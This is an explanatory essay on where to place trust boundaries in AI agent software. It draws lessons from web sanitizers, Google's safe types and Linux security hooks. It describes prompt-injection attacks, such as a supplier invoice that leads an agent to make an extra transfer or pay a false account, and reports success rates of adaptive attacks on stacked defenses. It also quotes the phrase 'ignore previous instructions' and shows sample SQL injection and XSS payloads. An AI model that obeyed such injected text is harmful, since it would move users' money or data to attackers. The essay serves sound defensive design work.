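# Centralized versus scattered trust boundaries in agent software

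## What is a trust boundary in an agent, and what would it mean to centralize it?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The user states a goal in plain language, the model turns it into steps, and the software runs each step through a tool, a function that can search a mailbox, open a file, send a message or move money. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, also include retrieval, which fetches documents, and a memory that persists between sessions. The model works from its context, one long sequence of text that holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have returned so far.

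Much of that text is untrusted data, such as an email, a web page or a tool's reply, which someone other than the user or the operator may have written. Prompt injection occurs when the model follows text in untrusted data as if it were an instruction from the user. Because the agent can use tools, it may then make a payment or delete a file. For this reason, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) treats injection as a problem of authorization, meaning who may cause which action.

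A trust boundary is a point in a program where data or requests from a less trusted party reach a more trusted part. Every agent has several. They are centralized if one component decides what untrusted data may influence, and scattered if each component decides this for the data that passes through it, with no rule that applies across components.

### Why the model has no boundary of its own

Databases once had a similar weakness. Text from a web form could end up inside a command in SQL, the language used to query databases, and the database would execute it. Parameterized queries fixed this by sending the command and the user's values separately, so that the database cannot read a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never allow such a fix, since a model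 only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) calls the joining of trusted and untrusted text in one token stream the "original sin" of these models.

Developers wrap the user's words in one kind of tag and a tool's output in another, and they train the model to rank the first above the second. Software can strip counterfeit tags before the text reaches the model, which weakens Bhattarai and Vu's objection that an attacker can imitate the tags because they are tokens too. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) present stronger evidence against relying on tags in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, where they measured how much genuine tags affect a model. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical web text inside each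 of five role tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% inside tags that marked everything as the user's words, so the scores depended on style and hardly at all on the tags. The gardening test used one small open model, but across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

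Some researchers have tried to build the separation between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) gives a token a different embedding (its numerical form inside the model) depending on whether it appears in an instruction or in data, on the premise that fine-tuning a standard architecture is not enough to enforce the separation. Current models resist prompt injection far better than older ones, but *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that even the most robust of seven, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood a strong automated attacker in only 66% of scenarios at the full query budget, with outside defenses switched off. Anyone who needs a firmer boundary has to put it in the code around the model.

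### Sources, sinks and the parts that must work

In OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machine, *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists these components between the goal and the action: a prompt builder, a parser that reads the model's reply, a tool dispatcher, a loader for add-on skills, a memory writer, a network client and a permission gate. All of them run with the full privileges of the person who launched the agent, so nothing inside the program limits the damage from a fault in any one of them.

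A source is where untrusted data enters, and a sink is an operation that does harm if such data controls it. A sanitizer is code, or another model, that checks, rewrites or marks the data so that it is safe for a particular use. The use matters, because text that is safe to display may be disastrous to run as a command. A policy, as NIST's *Glossary* from the US standards institute defines it, is a set of rules or statements that specify correct behavior. Zhang and colleagues sort the sinks of an agent under five boundaries, each with its own question:

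| Boundary | Typical sinks | Question for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Text entering the prompt | Prompt builder, memory writer | Can this text safely stand among trusted instructions? |
| Value entering execution | Shell commands, code loading, skill loader | Can the executor safely take this value? |
| Action reaching a resource | File and sandbox operations | Does the action stay within its sandbox, path and size limit? |
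| Data leaving the machine or entering a log | Web requests, logs, error messages | Is this address or message safe to emit? |
| Caller reaching a handler | Entry points, skill installation | May this caller use this function? |

No single sanitizer can handle all five, which is a fair argument for some local checks. But Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent can be unsafe even when each of its components is correct. For instance, a sandbox may confine the shell while the dispatcher resolves a tool's path outside the sandbox. Each part meets its own specification, and the fault lies in how they interact.

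The trusted computing base is all the parts that must work correctly for the security claim to hold, including whatever records where data came from. Narisetty and colleagues treat the developer's instructions and the user's direct input as trusted and everything else as untrusted, including the agent's stored memory and the output of other agents. They add that this classification can be wrong from the start if someone tricks the user into pasting a stranger's text.

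### One invoice, two builds

Suppose a user tells an assistant to pay the invoice that a supplier emailed this morning and to write back confirming payment. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test environment for agents that includes a case that closely resembles this one. One banking task is to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one of the attacker's goals is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

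The assistant fetches the email, extracts the text of the attached PDF and places that text in the context. The model picks out the payee, the account number and the amount. It calls the payment tool, calls the mail tool to confirm, and saves the supplier's details in memory for next month. The email and the PDF are sources, and so is the memory when the agent reads it back. Paying, sending and saving are sinks.

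An attacker who can write the PDF can add a sentence telling the model to make a second transfer, or put a false account number in the usual place. The false number is not strictly prompt injection, because it contains no instruction, but it still diverts the payment. The designer cannot forbid untrusted data from influencing the payment, because the user wants the invoice to set the amount.

In the scattered build, each part checks its own input. The mail reader discards messages that fail sender authentication, the PDF parser removes hidden text, and the memory writer rejects entries that look like commands. The payment tool verifies that the account number is well formed and the amount is under a limit. The false account number can still get through when all four checks work. The attacker may have taken over the supplier's real mailbox, and the digits are visible, contain no command and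 form a valid number. The missing check is whether an account number first seen in an email may determine who gets paid. The problem is worse a month later, when the number comes from the agent's own memory, because the payment tool's developer may have assumed that memory is safe.

In the centralized build, the model can only propose actions. Bhattarai and Vu describe a design in which the model writes a structured proposal, choosing from a finite list of action types, and a deterministic checker with no language model in it evaluates the proposal against the policy and the context. If the checker allows the proposal, a trusted adapter turns it into a real tool call. For the invoice, the policy could permit payments to accounts on the user's supplier list, require the user's approval for payments to any other account, and restrict confirmations to addresses on the same list. This policy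 would block both attacks because it does not depend on recognizing hostile text.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle more strictly: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. Some designs try to ensure this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans. In the invoice case, the supplier list provides part of this protection, because data the user entered determines the payee and the invoice supplies only the amount.

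The centralized build still has to trust many components. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) places the policy in a proxy between the agent and its tools. It trusts the platform, the proxy, the connector that translates requests for the proxy, the owner of the data policy and the backend. It treats the model, its prompt, text from tools and the arguments the agent writes as untrusted. It openly excludes paths that bypass the proxy, which is a large exclusion. In the scattered build, the mail reader, the parser, the memory writer and the payment tool would also have to be trusted, each for its own decisions.

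### Three things "centralized" can mean

NIST distinguishes a policy decision point, which determines whether a request is allowed, from a policy enforcement point, which intercepts the request and applies the decision. A designer can centralize either one without the other.

With one decision point, the payment tool, the mail tool and the memory writer each query the same policy service before acting. An operator can then change the rules in one place. But each tool's own code must contain the query, and if the author of a fourth tool leaves it out, that tool acts unchecked.

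With one enforcement point, every action passes through a single gate, even if that gate applies several sets of rules, such as the bank's limits, the supplier list and the user's approval. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes such a gate. Every approval goes to the same executor, which verifies a signed, single-use token tied to the task and then calls a separate policy function before any request reaches the email store. In most of the experiments, that policy matched the known right answer for each task. A result of zero unsafe actions therefore shows that the gate applied its policy, as the paper says, but doesn't show how good a policy people could write.

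Where a rule is enforced can matter more than how it is worded. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) calls the line between a model's decision and the resulting event in the world the "execution boundary", and describes it as the only place where enforcement is possible. It cites a test with the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The rate of unauthorized calls was 48.5–68.5% with prompt-only control. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt reduced it to 4.0–37.0%, and a proxy that filtered the list of tools before the agent received it eliminated unauthorized calls.

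Programmers often use "centralizing" more loosely to mean putting sanitizers in one shared library that many parts of the code call. A fix to the library then reaches every caller at once. But the boundary is still scattered, because each programmer decides whether to call the library and which function suits the operation that will use the data. Zhang and colleagues looked for flaws in OpenClaw with CodeQL queries, which search a program's structure. Their queries typically look for this kind of omission, where a function contains a risky operation but no guard.

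None of the three arrangements determines whether every route passes through the check, a property security engineers call complete mediation. It is one of three requirements for a reference monitor, which must also resist tampering and be small enough to verify.

### Forty routes, or three checks on one route

Suppose an agent has 40 routes from a source to a sink, and each has a 2% chance that its check is missing or wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one check is missing or wrong is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. Getting that below 5% would require an error rate of roughly 0.13% per route, or one in 780, which is hard to achieve when many people write the code.

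If all 40 routes instead go through one component that has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of any hole falls to 2%, but when the component is wrong, all 40 routes may be open at once. The expected number of open routes is 0.8 in both cases, so centralizing concentrates the holes in one rare event without lowering their average number. That is an improvement if a single open route is enough to empty the account, and a bigger one if reviewers give the one component the effort they would have spread over forty. But if developers have a 2% chance of failing to connect each route to the component, the chance of at least one bypass is 55% again.

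Layered checks are a different arrangement, in which several checks run in series on the same route. Three checks that each miss 10% of attacks let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, provided that their failures are independent, meaning that an attack that gets past one check is no more likely to get past the next. If the second and third each miss half of what reaches them, 2.5% gets through, which is 25 times as much. If all three miss the same attacks, 10% gets through and the two extra checks stop nothing that the first one missed.

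An adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and designs the attack for it, is working towards that last case. The developer measured the 10% on a fixed collection of attacks, whereas the attacker searches for one text that all three checks miss. Such a text is easier to find when the checks share a weakness. For example, three filters that look for command-like wording will all pass a false account number stated as a plain fact. Fixed collections reveal little even about single defenses. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 of them, with success rates above 90% for most.

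*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tested stacks of defenses. Fixed attacks succeeded in 0.0–0.4% of runs against three stacks. Attacks tailored to the complete stack succeeded in 8% of runs against one pair of checks, 11% against another pair, and 8% against a stack of four. With 100 runs per stack, the difference between 8% and 11% means little, but the increase from near zero is clear. The checks did help somewhat, since the same tailored texts succeeded in 14–44% of runs with no defense. The stack of four did no better against tailored attacks than the first pair, and it completed only 5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 77.5% for that pair. When a model searched for attacks automatically, it got through each stack on only one task out of eight or ten. The attacks it selected, whether or not they succeeded, often resembled ordinary task data, such as changed billing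 details.

Checks in series also change one another's input, which is a second reason not to multiply their error rates. In one task, the agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. The first check added marker characters to the title, which made it long enough for a second check to examine. The second check then deleted "Help" as an instruction. Chen and colleagues traced 30 of the 38 failures on ordinary tasks in the stack of four checks to interactions of this general kind.

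Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model: attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%, so some scenarios evidently stay hard however often the attacker tries. This favors the defender, but a 63% success rate is still a serious risk for someone whose assistant opens a hundred emails a day.

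Adding a third check between the PDF and the payment tool may well lower the risk on that route, but the chance that at least one of the other 39 routes has a hole is still about 55%.

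## What did web security learn from scattering sanitizers?

Web developers have had to keep strangers' text from controlling trusted software since the 1990s. They have tried checking the text at the input, at the output, and wherever a programmer thought to add a check. Two attacks illustrate the problem. In both, a program joins its own text to a stranger's, and other software runs the result as code.

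### Two attacks with one cause

SQL injection targets the database. Suppose a shop's website lets a visitor look up an order by its number:

```
query = "SELECT item FROM orders WHERE id = " + input
database.run(query)
```

A visitor who enters 17 sees order 17, but one who enters `17 OR 1=1` sees every order in the table, because 1=1 is true of every row. The database receives a single string, and nothing in it marks where the programmer's text ends and the visitor's begins.

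Cross-site scripting, or XSS, targets another user's browser. *Securing the Tangled Web* (Kern, 2014), by a security engineer at Google, uses the example of a photo-sharing site that tells one user when another has shared an album. In simplified form:

```
notice.innerHTML = "You are invited to view " + albumTitle
```

The browser parses anything assigned to `innerHTML` as HTML, so an attacker can name an album `<img src=x onerror=attack()>`. When the browser fails to load an image called x, it runs the attacker's function with all the rights the invited user has on the site.

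HTML escaping stops this attack. It replaces `<` with `&lt;`, which the browser displays as a character instead of treating it as the start of a tag. But other destinations need other sanitizers:

| Where the value ends up | What the attacker needs | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Text between HTML tags | A `<` that opens a new tag | Replacing `<` with `&lt;` |
| Address of a link | An address that starts with `javascript:` | Allowing only known schemes, such as https |
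| Quoted string in a script | A quotation mark that closes the string | Replacing the mark with the code `\u0022` |
| Number in a SQL query | Any further SQL | Accepting only digits, or sending the value separately |

HTML escaping leaves `javascript:attack()` unchanged because the string contains none of the characters it replaces, and escaping quotation marks leaves `17 OR 1=1` unchanged for the same reason. To pick the right sanitizer, a programmer has to know which software will parse the value, and in a large program that software may be many function calls away.

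### How often programmers chose the wrong sanitizer

*SCRIPTGARD*, a 2010 technical report by Saxena, Molnar and Livshits, measured how often working sanitizers were used in the wrong place in a commercial web application with more than 400,000 lines of server code. The application's developers had been careful to allow untrusted data in only a few kinds of places, always put quotation marks around HTML attributes, and audit their sanitizers heavily. The study assumed that each sanitizer did its own job correctly, and it ignored places where one was missing.

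The researchers modified the server code to track text they knew to be safe, such as constants in the program's source code, and treated all other text as untrusted. They didn't have to list every source of untrusted text, because any they forgot would count as untrusted by default. They then loaded the pages into a modified browser engine that recorded which of its parsers handled each untrusted piece, and in what order. Finally, they compared the sanitizers the program had applied with the ones this sequence of parsers required.

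The researchers observed 25,209 paths with some sanitization across 53 pages, and on 1,558 of them the sanitizer did not match its context. On 1,207 of those, nearly 5% of all the paths, they could not show that the data was safe despite the mismatch. In almost all the single-sanitizer mismatches they analyzed, the sanitizer was in a different function from the code that built the surrounding HTML, so choosing the right one depended on code elsewhere in the program.

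Another 285 errors came from the 3,245 paths with more than one sanitizer. In 273 of these, the program used two correct sanitizers in the wrong order, encoding a value for a script first and for HTML second. The script encoding turns a quotation mark into `\u0022`, which the HTML encoding leaves unchanged. When the page loads, the browser's script parser turns the code back into a quotation mark and passes it to the HTML parser, where it closes the link's address early and lets the attacker add new content to the tag. In the opposite order, the mark reaches the HTML parser as `&quot;` and stays an ordinary character.

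None of these errors was an actual vulnerability. Saxena and colleagues explain that text they had marked as untrusted was not necessarily under an attacker's control, and they partly credit the application's earlier testing. The study therefore measures how often careful programmers misjudge a route, not how often attackers get in. Even so, the 2% error rate assumed earlier for an agent with 40 routes looks rather optimistic by comparison. The errors were also not independent, since one misunderstanding accounted for 273 of them.

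### Why one check at the input or the output can fail

The obvious response is to sanitize everything in one place. Saxena and colleagues test this idea on code, typical of the application, that displays a link supplied by a user. The program first either uses the link as a plain address or puts it inside a call to a navigation script. It then either writes the result straight into the page or wraps it in a second script that writes it later. The link can therefore end up in four different contexts, although all four paths begin at the same input function and end at the same output function.

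A check at the input comes too early because it runs before the program selects the wrapping. The functions that select it are two calls away and may be in different files.

A check at the output has the opposite problem. By then the program has joined its own HTML to the user's text, and the same write operation serves all four paths. A sanitizer for HTML attributes works for the plain link but not for the link inside a script. Moving the check to the middle doesn't help much, because the right sanitizer still depends on the first choice. For example, a sanitizer for plain addresses should remove `javascript:`, but the programmer added that prefix on purpose on two of the paths.

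SCRIPTGARD, the researchers' tool, does correct sanitization at the output, with two additions. The program records which characters are untrusted, so the output code can separate them from the template. Security experts also write a single table matching each context with its sanitizer, and the tool uses it to work out the sequence of sanitizers for each path. An output check can therefore work if the program keeps information about a value's origin and context with the value. The researchers had built the analysis but only sketched the version that would repair live pages, so they had not measured its overhead.

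### Magic quotes, a central sanitizer in the wrong place

The web language PHP had already tried a central check at the input. Its "magic quotes" feature began in PHP 2 as a convenience for one type of database. From PHP 3, it put a backslash before every quotation mark, backslash and null character in form fields, web addresses and cookies before the programmer's code ran. The name O'Brien arrived as `O\'Brien`, which many databases read as O'Brien. The feature was on by default, so it gave some protection to beginners who had never heard of SQL injection.

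No programmer could forget to call this sanitizer, which is usually why people want a central one. But it applied one database's rule to all the data, regardless of where the data was going. *Improvements for PHP application portability in PHP.next*, a developer's blog post, contrasts two queries. The first puts a name between quotation marks, and the added backslashes keep an attacker's text inside them. The second takes a bare number, so the attacker needs no quotation mark and the backslashes do nothing. Some databases expect a doubled quotation mark instead of a backslash, and some character encodings let an attacker get around the backslash. Backslashes also don't stop a browser from parsing an HTML tag.

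The feature also covered only some sources. When a program saved `O\'Brien`, the database dropped the backslash and stored the plain name. If the program later used the stored name in a second query, the feature did not escape it again. The agent's memory creates the same gap in the invoice example.

Magic quotes also added backslashes to data that didn't need them. *Why not to use Magic Quotes*, a page of the PHP manual, gives the example of an email sent from a web form. Programmers had to remove these backslashes by hand, and code written for one setting did not work correctly under the other. A program meant to run on any server had to check whether the feature was on, remove the backslashes if it was, and then escape the data for its actual destination.

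PHP's core developers decided in 2005 to remove magic quotes. Olson (2008), in *Request for Comments*, set out the plan they accepted, under which PHP 5.3 would discourage the feature and a later version would drop it. Olson noted that the developers all thought it a poor solution, but that many people used it, left it on, or wrote code that tested for it. Three years later Convissor (2011), in *Request for Comments*, corrected the belief that it was already off. The configuration files that came with PHP disabled it, but PHP without such a file still turned it on and gave no warning. PHP 5.4 removed it in 2012. A central default is hard to withdraw once other people's code has adapted to it, even when its maintainers want it gone.

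The PHP Manual's *Magic Quotes* page recommends escaping data at runtime, as needed, instead of using magic quotes. This fixes the timing, because the programmer now knows where the data is going. But it also makes individual programmers responsible for each route again, as they were when they made the errors in the SCRIPTGARD study.

### Moving the decision into a small library

For SQL, the better repair was the parameterized query, in which a placeholder marks the spot where the value belongs:

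```
database.run("SELECT item FROM orders WHERE id = ?", input)
```

With parameters, the database treats `17 OR 1=1` only as an order number. But the same function will usually still accept a query string that a programmer has joined together by hand. *Secure by Design at Google* (Kern, 2024) therefore argues that advice to use parameters, backed by code review, is not enough. Every place that sends a query has to be safe for every possible input, and reviewers of a large program will miss some of those places.

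*Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) describes how Google made the compiler enforce this. A programmer's query must have a special type, `TrustedSqlString`, and the database wrapper rejects an ordinary string. The functions that build a `TrustedSqlString` accept only text that appears literally in the program's source code, which a tool can check before the program runs. Joining these pieces produces a string that also contains only text from the source code, so no visitor's text can become part of the command. The programmer can supply the visitor's value only as a parameter. A runtime check on the finished string could not achieve this, because a string doesn't record where its parts came from.

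HTML is harder because a page has so many contexts. Web frameworks commonly build pages from templates, which are pages with gaps for data. Older template systems escaped the data in every gap the same way, which let `javascript:` addresses through. A template system that escapes by context parses the template, works out whether each gap is ordinary text, a link, a script or something else, and inserts the matching sanitizer. This is reliable because the system parses the programmer's HTML before any untrusted data is added.

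Google's strict version also removes the option to turn escaping off. *Securing the Tangled Web* explains why, using the example of a user profile field that may contain fonts and links. The template's author disables escaping for this field, assuming that the site's text editor produces only harmless HTML, but an attacker can bypass the editor and send any HTML to the server. Kern suggests that such a bug could easily arise when the browser and server developers each think the other group has checked the field.

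The profile still needs its fonts, so Google introduced types for strings that are safe to use in a particular context. A `SafeHtml` value will not run an attacker's script when a page includes it as HTML, and a `SafeUrl` value will not run one when someone follows it as a link. The template leaves a `SafeHtml` value unescaped. To turn a stranger's HTML into `SafeHtml`, the server passes it through a sanitizing library. The library's last step is an "unchecked conversion", a function that gives any string the new type without inspecting it, and security experts must review every use of that function. The build tools also reject application code that writes directly to `innerHTML` or other raw sinks, with an error message that names the safe replacement. In Kern's experience, even medium-sized projects need this automatic enforcement because violations otherwise creep in.

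Hundreds of files still insert values into pages, but the code that decides what counts as safe is now confined to the template system, the sanitizing library and a few reviewed conversions. Each sink has a safe replacement that enforces this decision. The main difference from the shared library of sanitizers described earlier is that the build tools check whether every route passes through one of these replacements. If a programmer forgets to use the safe type, the build fails, so the mistake doesn't ship as a vulnerability the way a forgotten library call would.

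Kern makes a similar case for permission checks. If each function that answers web requests contains its own check, Kern writes, a reviewer has to reread them all for every release. Having the framework apply a stated policy before any request reaches the application lets the reviewer concentrate on the framework and the policy.

Programmers can get around the types in some languages by altering another module's private data, which can break a type's guarantee. A programmer could also copy a visitor's text into a `TrustedSqlString` one character at a time, by looking up each letter in a table of constants. Kern considers such code so obviously wrong that Google's developers are very unlikely to write it. He says the method protects well-meaning programmers from mistakes and is not meant for code written by people who may be hostile. This limit matters for agents that write and run their own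 code, because a stranger can use prompt injection to control what the agent writes.

### What Google's figures show

The earliest figures come from *Securing the Tangled Web*. One of Google's largest applications, with more than 1,000 templates, had 31 XSS bugs recorded for 2012. It moved to strict templates in early 2013 and had four bugs in the year to mid-2014, all in the first half of that period. A second application of similar size, still partway through the change, went from 21 to nine. Kern calls these numbers anecdotal because code size, complexity and developer training also affect bug counts, and two applications without a comparison group are not enough to separate those causes.

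Later figures cover far more software. Gmail alone once had tens of reported XSS bugs a year, but by 2024 the count across all applications on the hardened frameworks was in the low single digits. Kern reports that hundreds of applications have since averaged less than one XSS report a year in total, that Google Photos has never had one, and that for more than a decade no one has reported a SQL injection in the applications that use the safe database interfaces. These are Google's own counts, published by an engineer who helped design the method, and they leave out bugs that nobody found. Still, it's hard to see how better training alone could take hundreds of changing applications to nearly zero, particularly as Google had already found training and review insufficient.

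The effort was moderate for a company of Google's size, where a small team maintains the libraries and checks for thousands of developers. A company with three programmers could not easily build these tools and would depend on someone else to supply them.

Trusted Types is a browser feature that blocks ordinary strings at dangerous sinks, such as `innerHTML` and `eval`, which runs a string as code. A value must first pass through a function that the site's developers have registered. *Intent to ship* (Wang, 2025) announced the plan to turn the feature on in Firefox 148 and noted that Chromium has had it since version 83 and Safari since version 26. With the Firefox release, all the major browser engines support it (web.dev, *February 2026 Baseline monthly digest*, 2026).

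Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026) recommends combining Trusted Types with `setHTML`, a new method that sanitizes HTML as it inserts it. A site can then permit `setHTML` and block the unsafe methods, often without complicated rules of its own. But each site has to switch on enforcement, which covers only pages that scripts assemble in the browser, so HTML built on the server still needs safe templates. The browser also accepts a registered function that returns its input unchanged, so someone has to review registered functions, just as Google reviews its unchecked conversions.

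### How far the analogy reaches

All these repairs depend on a grammar. Saxena and colleagues call a sanitizer correct for a context if the browser's parser never leaves that context while reading untrusted text the sanitizer has processed. This definition is precise because the rules of HTML and JavaScript fix which characters close a string or open a tag. English has no such rules, so a sentence in an invoice can work as an instruction without containing any special character. There is then nothing to escape, and nobody can state what a correct sanitizer would have to guarantee. A filter can block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but David C points out that an attacker has endless ways to rephrase it.

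Safe types carry over to agent software only in part. A program can record that a piece of text came from a stranger's email, and that record stays correct whatever the text contains. Text that a model writes after reading the email is harder to label. `TrustedSqlString` works because joining constants yields only constants, whereas any part of a model's output may depend on any part of its context. The surrounding program must therefore either treat the whole output as untrusted or restrict its form, for instance with a typed channel that lets one model pass another only a number or a choice from a fixed list.

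The control of sinks carries over best to agents, because an agent's tools are ordinary functions. A build tool can stop any module from calling the bank except through a reviewed wrapper. David C likewise gives priority to conventional code that limits what the system can do, and describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them. David C argues that designers can repair a conventional deputy but not a model, so they should limit the harm the model can do. The post also recommends a rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. A supplier has no right to move money out of the user's account, so under this rule an assistant that had read the supplier's invoice couldn't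 move it without a further step, such as the user's approval.

Even a perfect equivalent of the parameterized query would not stop the false account number, because a database stores an attacker's number the same way it stores the real one.

Google's approach also benefited because most values a site puts on a page are names, messages and ordinary links. Google could therefore make escaping the default and leave the rare exceptions to expert review, as *Securing the Tangled Web* describes. But an agent's user often wants a stranger's text to affect what happens, as with the amount on the invoice. If a large share of an agent's routes need such an exception, the part experts must review will no longer be small.

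## What did operating systems learn from reference monitors?

Google could use its build tools to enforce use of the safe libraries because its own programmers wrote the code. An operating system has to run programs that strangers wrote, some of them hostile, and keep each one away from data its user is not allowed to see. The US Air Force faced this problem around 1970, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study it commissioned described the reference monitor, which is still the usual standard for judging a central check.

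### Anderson's three conditions

In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) began by explaining why existing systems failed. The hardware kept users' programs out of each other's memory, but the operating system mostly ran with that protection off because it needed access to all of memory. A flaw in any part of the operating system could therefore give an attacker control of the whole machine. Every part had to be correct, and nobody could establish that for a system of more than 100,000 instructions.

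Anderson's remedy was a component that checks every reference a running program makes to data, devices or other programs against what the program's user may do. It also checks the kind of access, so permission to read a file does not allow writing to it. The three conditions for a reference monitor come from this study: it must resist tampering, run on every reference (including those the operating system makes), and be small enough for analysis and tests to show that it is correct.

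Anderson favored machines on which a program can reach memory only through a table of descriptors, protected entries that each lead to one object. The processor consults the table at every reference, so programmers do not have to remember to call the monitor. The only software that still needs full trust is the code that records users' rights and the code that builds the tables. Anderson also kept policy out of the monitor, which confines programs while they run. A separate authorization mechanism records what each user may do.

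Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out eight design principles, three of which bear on where to put a check. Complete mediation and economy of mechanism (keeping the design as small and simple as possible) both favor a small central monitor. Least privilege, the rule that every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job needs, counts somewhat against one, because a component that carries out every protected operation must hold all the privileges at once.

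### One policy module and 190 hooks

Linux centralized access decisions but left enforcement spread through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Wright, Cowan and colleagues explain in *Linux Security Module Framework* that researchers had built many access control systems for Linux by the early 2000s, with little consensus on which was best. According to *Linux Security Modules*, in the Linux kernel documentation, Linus Torvalds therefore described a general framework that would let anyone load their own policy. Linux adopted it in 2003.

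The framework consists mainly of hooks. A hook is a call, placed just before a sensitive operation, to a function that the installed policy module supplies. The code below, slightly shortened, moves the reading position in an open file:

```
file = fget(fd);
retval = security_ops->file_ops->llseek(file);
if (retval) goto bad;
retval = llseek(file, ...);
```

The program passes in `fd`, the number it uses to refer to the file. The first line looks up the file by this number. The second line is the hook, which passes the file to the module. A module such as SELinux compares the request with rules the administrator wrote and returns zero to allow it. If it returns anything else, the third line exits the function before the fourth line performs the requested operation.

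The module is the decision point, and the second and third lines form an enforcement point. Kernel developers placed the hooks by hand. Kernel version 4.18.5 defined 190 of them in 15.8 million lines of code.

The Linux Security Modules framework places its authorization checks, called hooks, inside the kernel rather than at a single gate at the entrance, where every program's requests arrive. *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002) argues that this placement is safer and faster, but makes it harder to verify that the hooks cover everything. A hook inside the kernel receives the file itself, whereas a gate at the entrance would receive only a number or a name.

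### Two searches for missing hooks

Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, used a type checker to find missing hooks, much as Google later used one with `SafeHtml`. They gave the type `unchecked` to variables holding a protected object, such as a file, socket or process, and `checked` to an object that a hook had examined. Any function that read or changed a protected object had to receive a checked one. The type checker, CQUAL, followed the calls through the kernel and reported an error wherever an unchecked object could reach such a function. A modified compiler and some scripts added most of the types automatically, because there were too many to write by hand.

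The tool reported 524 error paths in four parts of Linux 2.4.9, of which 431 were in networking. Most were false alarms. Many led to functions that only initialize an object or count its users, and excluding those functions reduced the total to 126. The researchers were surprised to find only a couple of errors that an attacker could exploit, which speaks well of the developers who had placed the hooks.

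The error they demonstrated was in file locking. To lock a file, a program gives the kernel a number that refers to it. The kernel looks up the number, and the hook approves the file it finds. But the kernel then passes the number instead of the file to the locking function, which looks it up again. Between the two lookups, a second thread of the same program can make the number refer to another file, which the kernel locks without a check. The researchers note that `login` and `su` both try to lock a file that any user can read, so an attacker could interfere with them. The LSM (Linux Security Modules) developers fixed the flaw.

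In this case the hook was present and the policy module applied its rules correctly, but to the wrong file. Security engineers call this a check-to-use race, in which something changes between the check and the operation that relies on it. An agent's payment gate could have the same flaw if it approves a payment to a supplier by name and the payment tool then looks up the supplier's account number in an address book. Anyone who can edit the address book between those two steps can redirect the money.

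Another reported path was deliberate. A hook can check each call that reads a file, but a program can also map the file into its own memory and keep reading it there after an administrator changes the file's security settings. The LSM developers replied that checking every read was optional, and they documented the exception.

CQUAL could miss errors too. The main test showed only that some hook had examined an object, not that it was the right hook for the operation. It also ignored global variables and could mistake an unchecked object for a checked one when the program fetched it from inside another object.

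Seventeen years later, *PeX* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2019) examined the much larger version 4.18.5. Nobody had documented which kernel functions needed which checks, so the tool inferred this from the code. It started from the 190 hooks and six other well-known permission checks, found functions that wrapped them, and then identified the functions that these checks guarded. It issued a warning if one route from a user's program to a guarded function included the check and another did not. Tracing the routes was the hardest part, because in 115,000 places the kernel calls a function through a pointer, so the source code does not name the function that will run.

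PeX produced 2,088 warnings after grouping those about the same function. The researchers reviewed them by hand and reported 36 problems, of which kernel developers confirmed 14. Twelve concerned missing or inconsistent checks, and two concerned redundant ones. The true number of problems may be higher, because the researchers reported only cases they felt sure of and suspected they had overlooked others for lack of expertise. The developers declined to fix nine of the reported problems, which they considered impossible to exploit.

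One confirmed case involved symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. When a program uses the normal call to read where a link points, a hook for that operation runs first. The XFS file system has a second route to the same internal function through `ioctl`, a general-purpose call for special commands, but that route runs only the general `ioctl` hook. SELinux keeps separate rules for `ioctl` and for reading, so a program with `ioctl` permission could read the link without read permission. Some developers thought this was harmless because the route also required administrator privileges. The researchers disagreed because Linux Security Modules should limit the damage even from a compromised administrator's process.

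A hook therefore determines what the policy module decides, and a perfect policy can't make up for a hook that checks the wrong operation. Hook names can also mislead. The researchers reported that the code for starting programs never called a hook named `security_kernel_read_file`. Developers answered that this hook covers only firmware and kernel modules, but the researchers found no documentation of this limit, and another part of the kernel used the hook for other files. An administrator who took the name literally would write a rule that didn't work.

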